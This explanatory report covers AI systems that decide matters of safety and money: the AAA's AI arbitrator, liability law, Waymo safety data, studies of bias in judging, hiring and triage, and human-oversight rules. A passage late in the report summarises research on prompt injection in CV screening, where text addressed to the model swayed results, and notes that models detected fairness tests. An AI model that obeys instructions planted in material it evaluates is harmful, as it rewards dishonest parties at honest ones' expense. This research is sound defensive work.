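# AI systems that decide matters of safety and money: liability, human oversight and conflicts of interest

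## What are AI arbiters, and where do they already decide?

An AI arbiter is an AI system whose output decides, formally or in practice, a matter of someone's safety, money, care or work. Examples include software that refuses a loan, software that drafts the ruling in a building dispute, and a driving system that chooses between braking and swerving. The term is broader than "arbitrator", which in law means a private judge whom two parties agree to use instead of a court, although one of the clearest current examples is also an arbitrator in that sense.

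Automated decisions are older than modern AI. Lenders began scoring applicants with statistical formulas in the 1950s, and welfare and tax offices have long calculated entitlements by computer. In those systems, somebody wrote the rule and could show what it was. Developers now fit a model to past cases instead, and the resulting rule may be spread over millions of numbers. Language models can also process free text, such as contracts, medical notes and letters of complaint, so software can now make many decisions that used to need a human reader.

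The developer builds the system, and the deployer, such as a bank, hospital or government office, uses it to make or inform decisions. Some deployers are platforms, which run a market or service and decide between their own users, or between a user and themselves. The affected person is the one the decision is about. They often did not choose the system and may not know it exists.

### Recommending, deciding and acting

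An AI system recommends when a person receives its output and then makes the decision, as when clinical software suggests a diagnosis to a doctor. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), California enacted laws in September 2026 that require licensed healthcare providers to keep their own professional judgment when AI informs care.

A system decides when its output takes effect unless somebody steps in. An application scores below the cut-off and the refusal goes out.

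A system acts when it also carries out the decision, by steering a car, moving money or changing a computer system. This category includes AI agents, which are programs that take such actions with little step-by-step instruction.

If a reviewer has two minutes for each file and accepts nearly every recommendation, the system decides in practice, even if it is formally labelled advisory. The difference can matter legally. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, California's new employment law, SB 947, prohibits employers from relying "solely" on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Employers will want to know how much a person has to do before the reliance is no longer sole, and especially whether a signature is enough.

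### The chain behind a decision

Behind every decision of this kind lies a chain of choices, and different people control different links. A loan application shows them all.

The chain starts when the lender's managers choose an objective, which is what the system should predict or maximise, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The lender then gathers data from its own records, credit bureaus and the applicant. An error at the bureau carries into the later steps, and the applicant may never see it. The developer then builds the model, which turns an application into a number such as a 6% chance of default.

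That number leads to a decision only once someone sets a threshold. Suppose the lender earns £500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £9,500 on a default. If *p* is the chance of default, the expected profit is 500(1 − *p*) − 9,500*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 5%, so the lender refuses the applicant at 6%. This calculation includes only the lender's gains and losses. If a wrongful refusal also costs a sound borrower £500, and the lender counted that cost as its own, the break-even point would rise to about 9.5% and the same applicant would get the loan. The model is equally accurate in both cases. The threshold depends on whose losses are counted, and the deployer usually decides that alone.

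Human review, if there is any, comes after the threshold. The deployer picks the reviewers and decides how much time they have, what they see and whether they may overrule the system. The decision is then carried out, for example through a refusal letter, a withheld payment or a turn of the steering wheel. The last step is an appeal. The affected person controls only whether to start one, and control then passes at least partly to outsiders such as an ombudsman, a regulator or a court.

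Some systems operate without human review or a meaningful appeal. A car that must brake within half a second can't wait for a reviewer, and an appeal can't undo a collision. In such cases, whoever chose the objective, the data and the model has almost all the control, and made those choices long before the system encountered the person affected.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

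The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit body founded in 1926, administers private dispute resolution in the United States. Its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (3 November 2025) announced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties that need no witnesses. The association has since extended the service to commercial cases, according to its *AI Arbitrator* page.

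The association built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. *International Arbitration* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that they trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards (arbitrators' rulings) and refined it with examples that experts had labelled. In effect, the awards also set much of the system's objective, since a good draft is one that reasons as the association's arbitrators have reasoned before. The system could therefore repeat any habitual mistakes in those awards.

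Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, the claimant files online and pays $2,500. The other side then has ten business days to agree to AI-led arbitration. If it declines, the association refunds the fee, and the dispute goes to the association's ordinary arbitration if the parties had already contracted to bring it there. By agreeing, both parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator then reviews and finalises.

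The parties argue the case in writing, without a hearing. The claimant files first, then the respondent, then the claimant again, and each has ten business days to submit arguments, evidence and legal authorities. A counterclaim adds one more round. The AI and the human arbitrator may consider only these filings. The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and authorities, and the parties check the summaries and comment on them. The AI then analyses the main issues, takes feedback on that analysis from the human arbitrator, and drafts an award with brief reasons, including any damages and costs. The human arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part before signing. After that, a party has ten business days to ask for the correction of clerical or arithmetical errors, but the arbitrator cannot reopen the merits.

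The parties can correct the AI's account of what they argued, but the American Arbitration Association confirms that they do not see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award. The AI, not the parties, selects the human arbitrator from the association's national roster. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the association removes the arbitrator and the AI appoints another.

A Mondaq article (2026) on how arbitral institutions handle AI criticises both features. The AI selects arbitrators on unpublished criteria, although parties usually value the freedom to choose their own, and a first draft tends to fix the tone and substance of the final text. *Could AI Adjudicators Become A Reality?* (2026), by the Scottish law firm Brodies, is more favourable. It argues that the human arbitrator is in much the same position as a traditional decision-maker because they can read everything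 the AI had. But it also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Brodies suggests that showing the draft to the parties would help, but that they would then argue the whole case again and lose much of the saving. Arbitrators have the power to rewrite a wrong draft, but how often they do so would have to be measured.

The American Arbitration Association says its tool does not decide cases on its own, but its rules refer to a preliminary decision. The process seems to fall between recommending and deciding, and is closer to recommending if the human arbitrator works through the evidence before reading the draft. ADR Chambers, a Canadian competitor, offers a small-claims service called aiADR that is closer to deciding. The AI makes findings of fact and law and reaches a decision, and a human arbitrator then confirms that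 the reasoning is sound (ADR Chambers, 2026).

The association advertises resolution 20–25% faster and costs 35–45% lower, but these are its own figures. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published three weeks before the launch, attributes nearly the same numbers to early testing. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reported that the system had not yet issued its first award as of March 2026, in part because both sides must agree to use it. The association also told Akin Gump that it projected 30 to 45 days for a typical case instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40–50%, which is about twice the advertised one. But if both parties use all the time the rules allow, the stages take 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the feedback stage. For its projection, the association must be assuming that parties file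 early or counting the days from a later starting point.

According to the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of July 2026, the platform takes only claims for money and offers no binding arbitration in California. The notes give no reason for the California limit. The faults that engineers had fixed included one that let the system determine an award from an incomplete issue analysis and another that let arbitrators move on to the amounts before giving their required feedback on the issues. Four faults remained open. The analysis of the key issues sometimes failed to generate, the case summary sometimes failed to appear, a summary page could wrongly indicate that the claimant had filed no position statement, and parties could receive duplicate emails about a final award. These are all ordinary software defects rather than problems with the AI's legal reasoning, but all except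 the duplicate emails affect steps where humans are supposed to review the case.

Before the launch, the American Arbitration Association wrote that the human arbitrator must catch and correct any errors and remains accountable. Under its rules, however, the parties agree that neither the association nor the arbitrator is liable for any act or omission in the case. The arbitrator therefore has to check for errors but does not have to compensate the parties for any that are missed. Akin Gump notes that the association's ordinary international rules also exclude arbitrators' liability, so the exclusion is not specific to AI.

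A losing party could still challenge the award in court. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, said in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that federal law lets judges overturn an award only if the arbitrator exceeded his powers, committed misconduct or showed bias. Courts generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning, and Horton doubted that a judge would overturn an award even if the software had cited a case it invented.

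Arbitrators may face legal limits on handing the decision itself to AI. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) reports that a Quebec court annulled an award because the arbitrator had improperly delegated his authority to AI. From 1 January 2027, a California statute will forbid arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. A preliminary decision by an AI is hard to reconcile with that wording, unless courts treat the human review as the whole decision. While the California bill was still before the legislature, Horton told Bloomberg Government that a categorical state ban on AI in arbitration risked conflict with federal law.

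### Decisions that nobody opted into

The AI arbitrator decides disputes only between parties who have agreed to use it, and most of them are businesses with a contract and some prospect of a lawyer. People affected by other AI decisions rarely have that choice. A pedestrian has no agreement with the company whose driving software determines whether a car stops. Health insurers use predictive software to judge which treatments to cover and for how long, and the patient may see only the refusal. A lender's model can reject a credit application before any employee has opened it. Employers buy screening tools that rank or reject job applicants, who often cannot tell whether a person read their applications. Governments use matching software to flag benefits claimants for fraud, and those claimants cannot choose another provider. Fraud filters block card payments automatically, and AI agents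 increasingly buy services, commit funds and accept terms with no human review at the time, according to the National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era*.

When no agreement sets out in advance who bears the cost of a mistake, the general law determines it through several routes, which have quite different conditions.

### Routes to a remedy

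For people who have a contract, suing under it is the simplest route to compensation. A policyholder whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim can sue for the money the policy promised, whether a clerk or a model refused it, and she need not explain how the software went wrong. Contract law also routinely compensates lost money. But the deployer usually wrote the terms and may have capped or excluded its liability, as the arbitration association did. The affected person seldom has a contract with the developer, and a rejected job applicant typically has no contract with anyone involved.

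A negligence claim requires no contract. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty to take reasonable care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of harm for which the law gives compensation. She can sue any party involved in building or using the system, such as a developer that tested it poorly or a deployer that gave its reviewers no time to read. Negligence is hard to prove because the defendant holds the records. A model with a known error rate will also sometimes be wrong even though everyone involved took reasonable care, and a person who suffers a loss from such an error cannot recover it in negligence.

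Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by its defective product, even if it was careful. American courts developed the rule in the 1960s, and European legislators adopted a version in 1985. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If the claim is that the design itself was defective, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, so they consider much of what they would in a negligence case. Lawyers have long disputed whether software counts as a product, but under the European Union's revised rules it now does.

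An employer can also be liable for an employee's wrong, which is called vicarious liability. If an employee carelessly injures someone in the course of his work, the employer must pay, even if it chose and supervised him well. Similarly, contract law binds a business to the deals its agent (a person who acts on its behalf) makes within the authority it gave him. Both rules require someone who can commit a wrong or hold authority, and software has no legal personality. A claimant can therefore use vicarious liability against the employer of a careless human reviewer, but she cannot simply treat the model as the employee. Courts have tended to treat a program as the tool of whoever runs it. This leads to much the same result when the program does what its user intended, but the result is less certain when it does not.

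Discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, landlords and others to treat people worse because of characteristics such as race, sex or disability. In many legal systems it also forbids a neutral-looking rule that puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification, even if no one intended it. This suits automated decisions rather well, because a model applies the same rule to thousands of people and produces figures that can show a pattern. The law can also compensate people for a lost job or loan without any physical injury. But it does not cover inaccuracy alone, so a hiring tool that rejects good candidates at random, equally across all groups, does not break it.

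Regulators, rather than the people affected, initiate regulatory fines. They can act on a pattern of small errors that no individual would find worth a lawsuit, and they can demand documents that a claimant might never obtain. The money normally goes to the state, however. A California law of September 2026 on customer-service chatbots, for example, provides for fines but gives customers no right to sue. Holland & Knight report that large businesses must make a good-faith effort to connect customers who ask for a human agent to one within 15 minutes during business hours, and face fines of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Some regulators can also order compensation, but whether they do depends on their powers and priorities.

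### Why injury and lost money take different routes

Negligence and product liability law developed mainly to deal with physical injury and property damage. Courts in common-law countries generally refuse negligence claims for pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury or property damage, unless the parties had a special relationship, such as a professional adviser and a client who relied on the advice. Someone who loses three months' wages because an automated van broke her leg can therefore claim them from whoever is liable for the collision, but if she loses the same wages because a screening tool wrongly rejected her job application, she usually cannot claim them unless discrimination law or a specific statute helps her.

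Courts give several reasons for distinguishing financial loss from physical injury. The best known comes from the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who feared in 1931 that accountants would be exposed to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A careless financial statement can cost money to anyone who hears of it, whereas a car can injure only the people in its path. Judges add that businesses can share out financial risks by contract beforehand, which strangers in a collision cannot do. Economic losses are also often transfers, as when the job one applicant loses goes to another, whereas nobody gains from a broken leg. Most people also think life and health deserve more protection than wealth.

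These reasons fit some AI arbiters badly. A system that refuses a benefit or a loan refuses it to a named person, and the sum at stake is often on the form. The class of claimants is large but hardly indeterminate, because the deployer has a list of them. Most of them never had the chance to negotiate, so they could not have divided the risk by contract. The argument from transfers is stronger for jobs, where another applicant gains, than for a disability payment that the claimant needed to live on. These problems do not show that courts should abandon the rule, which also protects defendants from many small claims over merely debatable decisions.

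Decisions about health cover can affect both money and safety. Suppose an insurer's software wrongly ends payment for a patient's stay in a rehabilitation clinic. If she stays on at her own expense, she has lost money, and her natural claim is under the policy. If she cannot afford to stay, goes home too early, falls and breaks a hip, she has been physically injured and may have a claim in negligence, though it would be hard to settle whether the insurer owed her a duty of care and whether the refusal caused the fall. Which law applies to the same software error therefore depends on whether she can afford to stay in the clinic.

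## How good are their decisions compared with people's?

Wrong decisions by AI systems are a bigger problem if they happen often and if people would have decided better. Researchers can compare AI systems with people fairly well for driving, because a collision is plainly a bad outcome and somebody usually records it. The comparison is harder for court rulings, job applications and loans, because people either disagree about the right answer or never learn it.

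### What counts as a good decision

Accuracy is the share of decisions that turn out right once the outcome is known, such as whether a borrower repaid. Consistency means that similar cases get similar decisions, including when the same case comes up twice. A perfectly consistent system can still make bad decisions. For example, a lender that refuses every applicant treats them all the same, including those who would have repaid.

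A system has equal error rates if it makes mistakes equally often against each group. This is hard to achieve when the outcome being predicted is more common in one group. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 200 in group A would default but only 100 in group B. The lender's model catches 60% of the future defaulters in each group, and half of the people it refuses in each group would have defaulted. It therefore refuses 240 people in group A, including 120 who would have repaid, and 120 in group B, including 60 who would have repaid. Those wrongly refused are 15% of the 800 people in group A who would have repaid, and under 7% of the 900 in group B. Refusals are equally reliable in both groups, but people who would have repaid are more than twice as likely to be refused if they are in group A. The lender can equalise those percentages only by letting refusals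 become less reliable in one group or by catching a smaller share of that group's defaulters.

A good decision-maker also resists manipulation. A party with money at stake should be able to change the result only by supplying relevant facts and arguments. People can flatter, bribe or lie to a human official, but software that reads free text has an extra weakness, because the text it assesses can contain instructions that it may follow.

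### When nobody knows the right answer

A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications and approves 700, of which 665 are repaid and 35 end in default. Nobody knows whether the 300 rejected applicants would have repaid. The lender's accuracy could be anywhere from 66.5%, if all of them would have repaid, to 96.5%, if all of them would have defaulted, and its records can't show where in that range it falls. Employers have the same problem with the applicants they reject. If a lender or employer retrains its model on its own records, a mistaken prejudice against some type of applicant can persist, because the records don't show how the rejected applicants would have done.

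The most direct way for a lender to find out how many sound borrowers its model turns away is to approve a random sample of applicants below the cut-off and see how many repay. The lender loses money on those who default. Tracking how refused applicants repay loans from other lenders is cheaper but less reliable, because those lenders also chose whom to approve.

In a building dispute, no later event shows whether the contractor deserved an extra month. Researchers usually treat an AI's agreement with experts as accuracy in such cases, but it only measures how closely the AI's decisions match theirs. If two arbitrators agree with each other in 80% of cases, a model that agrees with one of them in 80% of cases does as well on this measure as the other arbitrator, but the figure doesn't show whether any of the three is right.

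Many of the experiments below change one detail that should be irrelevant, such as an applicant's name, and check whether the decision changes. A changed decision shows a fault even when nobody knows the right answer. But a model that passes may still decide badly, because it could be making the same mistake in both versions.

### Driving

The strongest evidence on physical safety concerns Waymo, the American robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody behind the wheel. It compares their crash rates with human rates calculated from police reports and state mileage figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a later study of how the mix of crashes changes when software drives, found that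 crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most. The 2025 study is Waymo's own research, but it appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, and outsiders can repeat the calculation because the crash reports are public.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes that seriously injure or kill someone, it reports a rate of 0.01, which is 95% lower than the human rate of 0.21. Journal reviewers have examined the method but not these newer totals.

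The human rate depends on several choices Waymo makes. People do not report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the police count to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would drop to about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage to about 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, and it leaves freeways out of the human figures.

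The choice of which drivers to compare against probably matters more. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That baseline is right for judging whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall, if they replace average drivers. A passenger who would otherwise have hired a sober professional needs a different baseline, and so does a court, because courts judge negligence by what a reasonably careful driver would have done. Waymo replies that no public data give crash rates for taxi drivers, and that nobody knows how many miles people drive while alert and unimpaired. It does compare its software's collision avoidance with a model of an alert, unimpaired driver, but it has no equivalent comparison for real crashes.

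In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published an outside check of Waymo's safety record. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions that companies must file with the federal regulator and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They kept only 22% of the crashes, because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places and years. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes over about 50 million miles, very close to Waymo's own figure. The institute's research is not wholly separate from Waymo's, because it needed Waymo's crash reports and the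 mileage that Waymo volunteers. Waymo's website also quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

The results also vary by city. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures could be correct, because the two studies count different kinds of crash over different periods, and only Waymo adjusts for where in the city its cars drive.

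All this evidence comes from Waymo, whose competitors do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. It also comes from cities with little snow. Deaths are still too rare to compare with confidence. American drivers have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would have had only about three over the whole distance Waymo has driven. The difference in injuries, though, is large enough to remain under any reasonable baseline the available data allow.

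### Judging

Surveys suggest that a majority of US federal judges already use AI in some capacity, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. One appellate judge consulted a model on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

The best-known direct comparison is *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025; last revised October 2025), by two researchers at that school. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an exercise that 31 federal judges had already done, a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The facts came from a real trial at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's ruling followed precedent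 (earlier decisions on the same point) or departed from it. Of these two factors, only precedent should matter in law.

GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and hardly at all to sympathy. Human judges were more easily swayed by how sympathetically a party was portrayed, which was legally irrelevant. A *Washington Post* piece, extracted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, said the judges' response could be a sign of either fallibility or superior wisdom. Posner and Saran later tried a more technical problem about which state's law applied to a dispute. GPT followed the law in every version, under both fixed rules and flexible standards, while some judges made errors even under the fixed rule.

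A decision-maker that follows the rule more often is more predictable and protects an unlikeable party who is legally in the right, which is valuable in, say, a claim for an unpaid invoice. Whether it judges better overall depends on what judges are for. Posner and Saran argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because they can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. They also point out that law students given the same exercise decided much as GPT-4o did, and infer that the model is the worse judge unless students are better judges than professionals. They assume that judges depart from precedent because they are wise. Some judges may have done so out of sympathy, and the same habit could hurt a party they dislike.

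The war crimes experiment is also narrow. Its 31 judges were spread over four versions, with about eight judges in each. Everyone received the same settled facts, whereas many real disputes depend on which witness to believe. Running the model hundreds of times would not make the experiment broader, because it would still cover only one case.

Much of the law depends on whether somebody behaved reasonably, not on a precise rule. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), from Duke University Law School, compared the answers of 26 language models with those of human participants on 25 questions of this kind. The models' answers were generally similar to people's but varied less, and the models occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. They also tended to favour the government and corporations more than people did. This matters for AI arbiters because a benefits claimant's opponent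 is the government and a consumer's is usually a company. The study does not show whether the models or the people were right, since its baseline was ordinary opinion, but even a slight tendency to favour their opponents would cost claimants a lot of money over thousands of cases.

Models also share some human biases and exaggerate others. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found a weaker halo effect in models than in people, meaning that a person's prestige did less to improve the models' assessments of them. But the models showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think someone is a better person because they were wronged. The results varied considerably between models and between runs of the same model. A party to a dispute would have reason to object if the outcome depended on which run the court used.

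### Hiring, lending and triage

The standard test for discrimination in hiring is to send out matching CVs under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this test to 14 language models, using some 6,000 real job advertisements. They made 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively black one, and asked each model whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, invited only the candidate with the white name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The gap was somewhat smaller, at 1.6 points, in a field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies.

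Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most also favoured women, one by 5.8 points. OpenAI's newest model in the study, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues think that developers overcorrected when they tried to train out the original bias, and that the overcorrection later shrank. This is plausible, but the study did not test the cause. An employer who chose a model in 2024 because it no longer favoured white men could have ended up with one that had a smaller bias against them.

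More recent models seem close to neutral. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five current models, covering job applications, loan files and emergency patients. They varied only the name, and asked the models to rate applicants one at a time, give a yes-or-no decision or rank four together. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the estimated gap was 0.2 points, with a margin of less than half a point either way, which rules out all but a very small gap. The ranking results for loans and triage were less precise, so a modest penalty remains possible there.

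The two studies need not conflict. Both tested Qwen3.5, and Gao and colleagues found that it favoured black names by about one point, a difference that could easily disappear in an average over five models. Both studies also rely on names, but a real application can reveal someone's background through a school, an address or a way of writing. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their results do not certify any system as fair. When they showed the models side-by-side applications that differed only in the name, the models nearly always detected a fairness test and ranked everyone equally, so the researchers had to hide the comparison among applicants of varying quality.

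The order in which candidates appeared had at least as much influence as their names. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first candidate in a list of four gained about a tenth of a place, roughly twice the largest effect for any group, although the data cannot confirm that the order effect is larger. Rewording the instructions made no detectable difference. Roy, Majumdar and Deb found stronger order effects when models compared two CVs directly (*Can AI Judge You?*, 2026). They tested four models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs, and built the CVs so that some candidates clearly had more of the required qualifications than others. Numerical scores reflected those differences better than pass-or-fail decisions did, so an employer can make the same model a better or worse judge by changing the form of the question. Like Vohra and Ravikiran, they found little or no bias by name, including for Indian surnames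 associated with caste.

Medical triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, can be tested against doctors' opinions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the true emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill within days if untreated. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports no significant effect of race or gender. But when the description played down the symptoms, the odds of a shift towards less urgent advice rose almost twelvefold. An increase of that size would raise a 10% chance of such a shift to about 57%.

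Other models do better on other tests. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covered breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash of 16% and Grok 4.1 of 22%. The cases were different, so the figures do not show how much the technology has improved.

Few triage studies test people alongside the AI. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared ratings by nurses and two older AI models with physicians' ratings of about 1,500 children. Nurses matched the physicians in 53% of cases, ChatGPT 4o in 76% and Grok 3 in 47%, so whether AI did better than nurses in this study depended on the model. The physicians' ratings are also only a proxy for what the children needed, and a nurse who noticed a danger that the physicians missed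 would have been scored as wrong.

### Can a party's own text sway the model?

Applicants can manipulate CV-screening software by including text addressed to it, at least when the deployer has taken no precautions. A language model receives the CV and the deployer's instructions in the same form, so it may treat text in the CV as an instruction rather than as evidence. When Roy and colleagues tested this, the applicant's text succeeded about 96% of the time in their least protected set-up. The rate fell below 6% when they clearly separated the CV from the instructions and told the model who had authority to change the rules, though this protection worked better for some models than for others.

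In the same study, Roy and colleagues looked at requests from inside the company. A human resources manager may be allowed to waive a requirement for one candidate, while an ordinary recruiter is not, so a system that refused every such request would block legitimate exceptions. Unauthorised requests succeeded about 65% of the time without safeguards and 1% with them. The researchers also found that a successful attack could leave the stated reasons inconsistent with the decision, and that such inconsistencies sometimes appeared even when the decision had not changed. A reviewer might therefore find a sensible explanation for a manipulated result.

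Even a rate of 6% is high for a system that handles a hundred thousand applications, if many applicants try to cheat. Successful cheating also rewards dishonest applicants at the expense of honest competitors, who never find out.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) collected 432,000 decisions on controversial criminal cases from 20 models playing jurors with assigned backgrounds and political views. The simulated jurors were more lenient towards defendants with backgrounds like their own and harsher towards those with opposite ones, and this match influenced their decisions more than any other single factor studied. Because the backgrounds and views were assigned, the result does not show that a model without them would be partial in this way. It does suggest that a deployer who gives an AI arbiter a personality could also be choosing which parties it will favour.

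### Why a better average does not settle liability

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good candidates. If their recruiters make mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the same good candidate is one in ten billion. If all ten instead use one model that gives a candidate the same result every time, the chance is one in ten. Both cases produce the same number of wrongful rejections, but in the second they all fall on the same people. A more accurate model that wrongly rejected only 5% would halve the number of mistakes but still shut one in twenty good candidates out of all ten jobs. Human recruiters are not really independent, since they share prejudices and fashions, so the true difference is smaller. Even so, a candidate whom one recruiter dislikes can usually hope that another will judge her differently.

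Buying from different developers may not restore that variety. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of how models answer legal questions, found that people disagreed with each other much more than models did, even across different model families, settings and prompts. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* also found models more uniform than people. Neither result directly measures how often models make the same mistake, and agreement is welcome when the shared answer is right. But if models do share a mistake, a second opinion from another model will tend to repeat it, and an appeal that uses similar software will give the affected person little protection.

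A system that injures fewer people overall can also change who gets hurt. On Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections over the same distance, and Waymo had 15. Rear-end injury crashes fell much less, from an expected 169 to 88. They make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, against about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars are seldom the ones that run into somebody else, so many of these crashes may be another driver's fault. Even so, some of the people hurt in them might have been unharmed if a person had been driving.

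Courts decide claims by particular people about particular events. A surgeon who carelessly leaves a swab inside a patient must compensate him in full, even if her patients survive more often than her colleagues' patients. Similarly, a low crash rate may help a developer show that its car's general design was reasonable, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the car should have detected the pedestrian it hit. That depends on what the sensors recorded in the seconds before the collision.

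## Does a human reviewer catch the wrong decisions?

Legislators often require a person to check automated decisions in case they are wrong. This is a form of human oversight, which means any arrangement that lets a person understand, check, override or stop an AI system. Reviewers also make mistakes, so a reviewer improves the results only if the errors she corrects outweigh the good decisions she overturns. This is hard when the system is already fairly accurate, and neither the European nor the Californian law described below sets a standard for it.

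### What the law asks for

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Its oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), these include systems used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what an overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

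- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions and unexpected results;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this extra requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

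The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. But the article lets them organise their own resources and sets no minimum time for each case. A regulator could still argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read the file.

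These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products that EU safety law regulates.

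California's SB 947, which governs employers' use of automated systems, will apply sooner, from 1 July 2027. It bars employers from using such a system to infer an employee's protected status, such as race or disability, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and penalise them for it. Its rules on human review cover only decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), requires employers who rely on one "primarily" to have a person corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other information, such as personnel files, samples of work or witness interviews. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

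The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result. If someone shows in a dispute that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer must prove that it complied or that it did not primarily rely on the system. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the statute does not define "primarily relies" and predicts litigation over the term. Employers have an incentive to claim that they did not primarily rely on the system, because they then don't have to corroborate the result or notify the worker.

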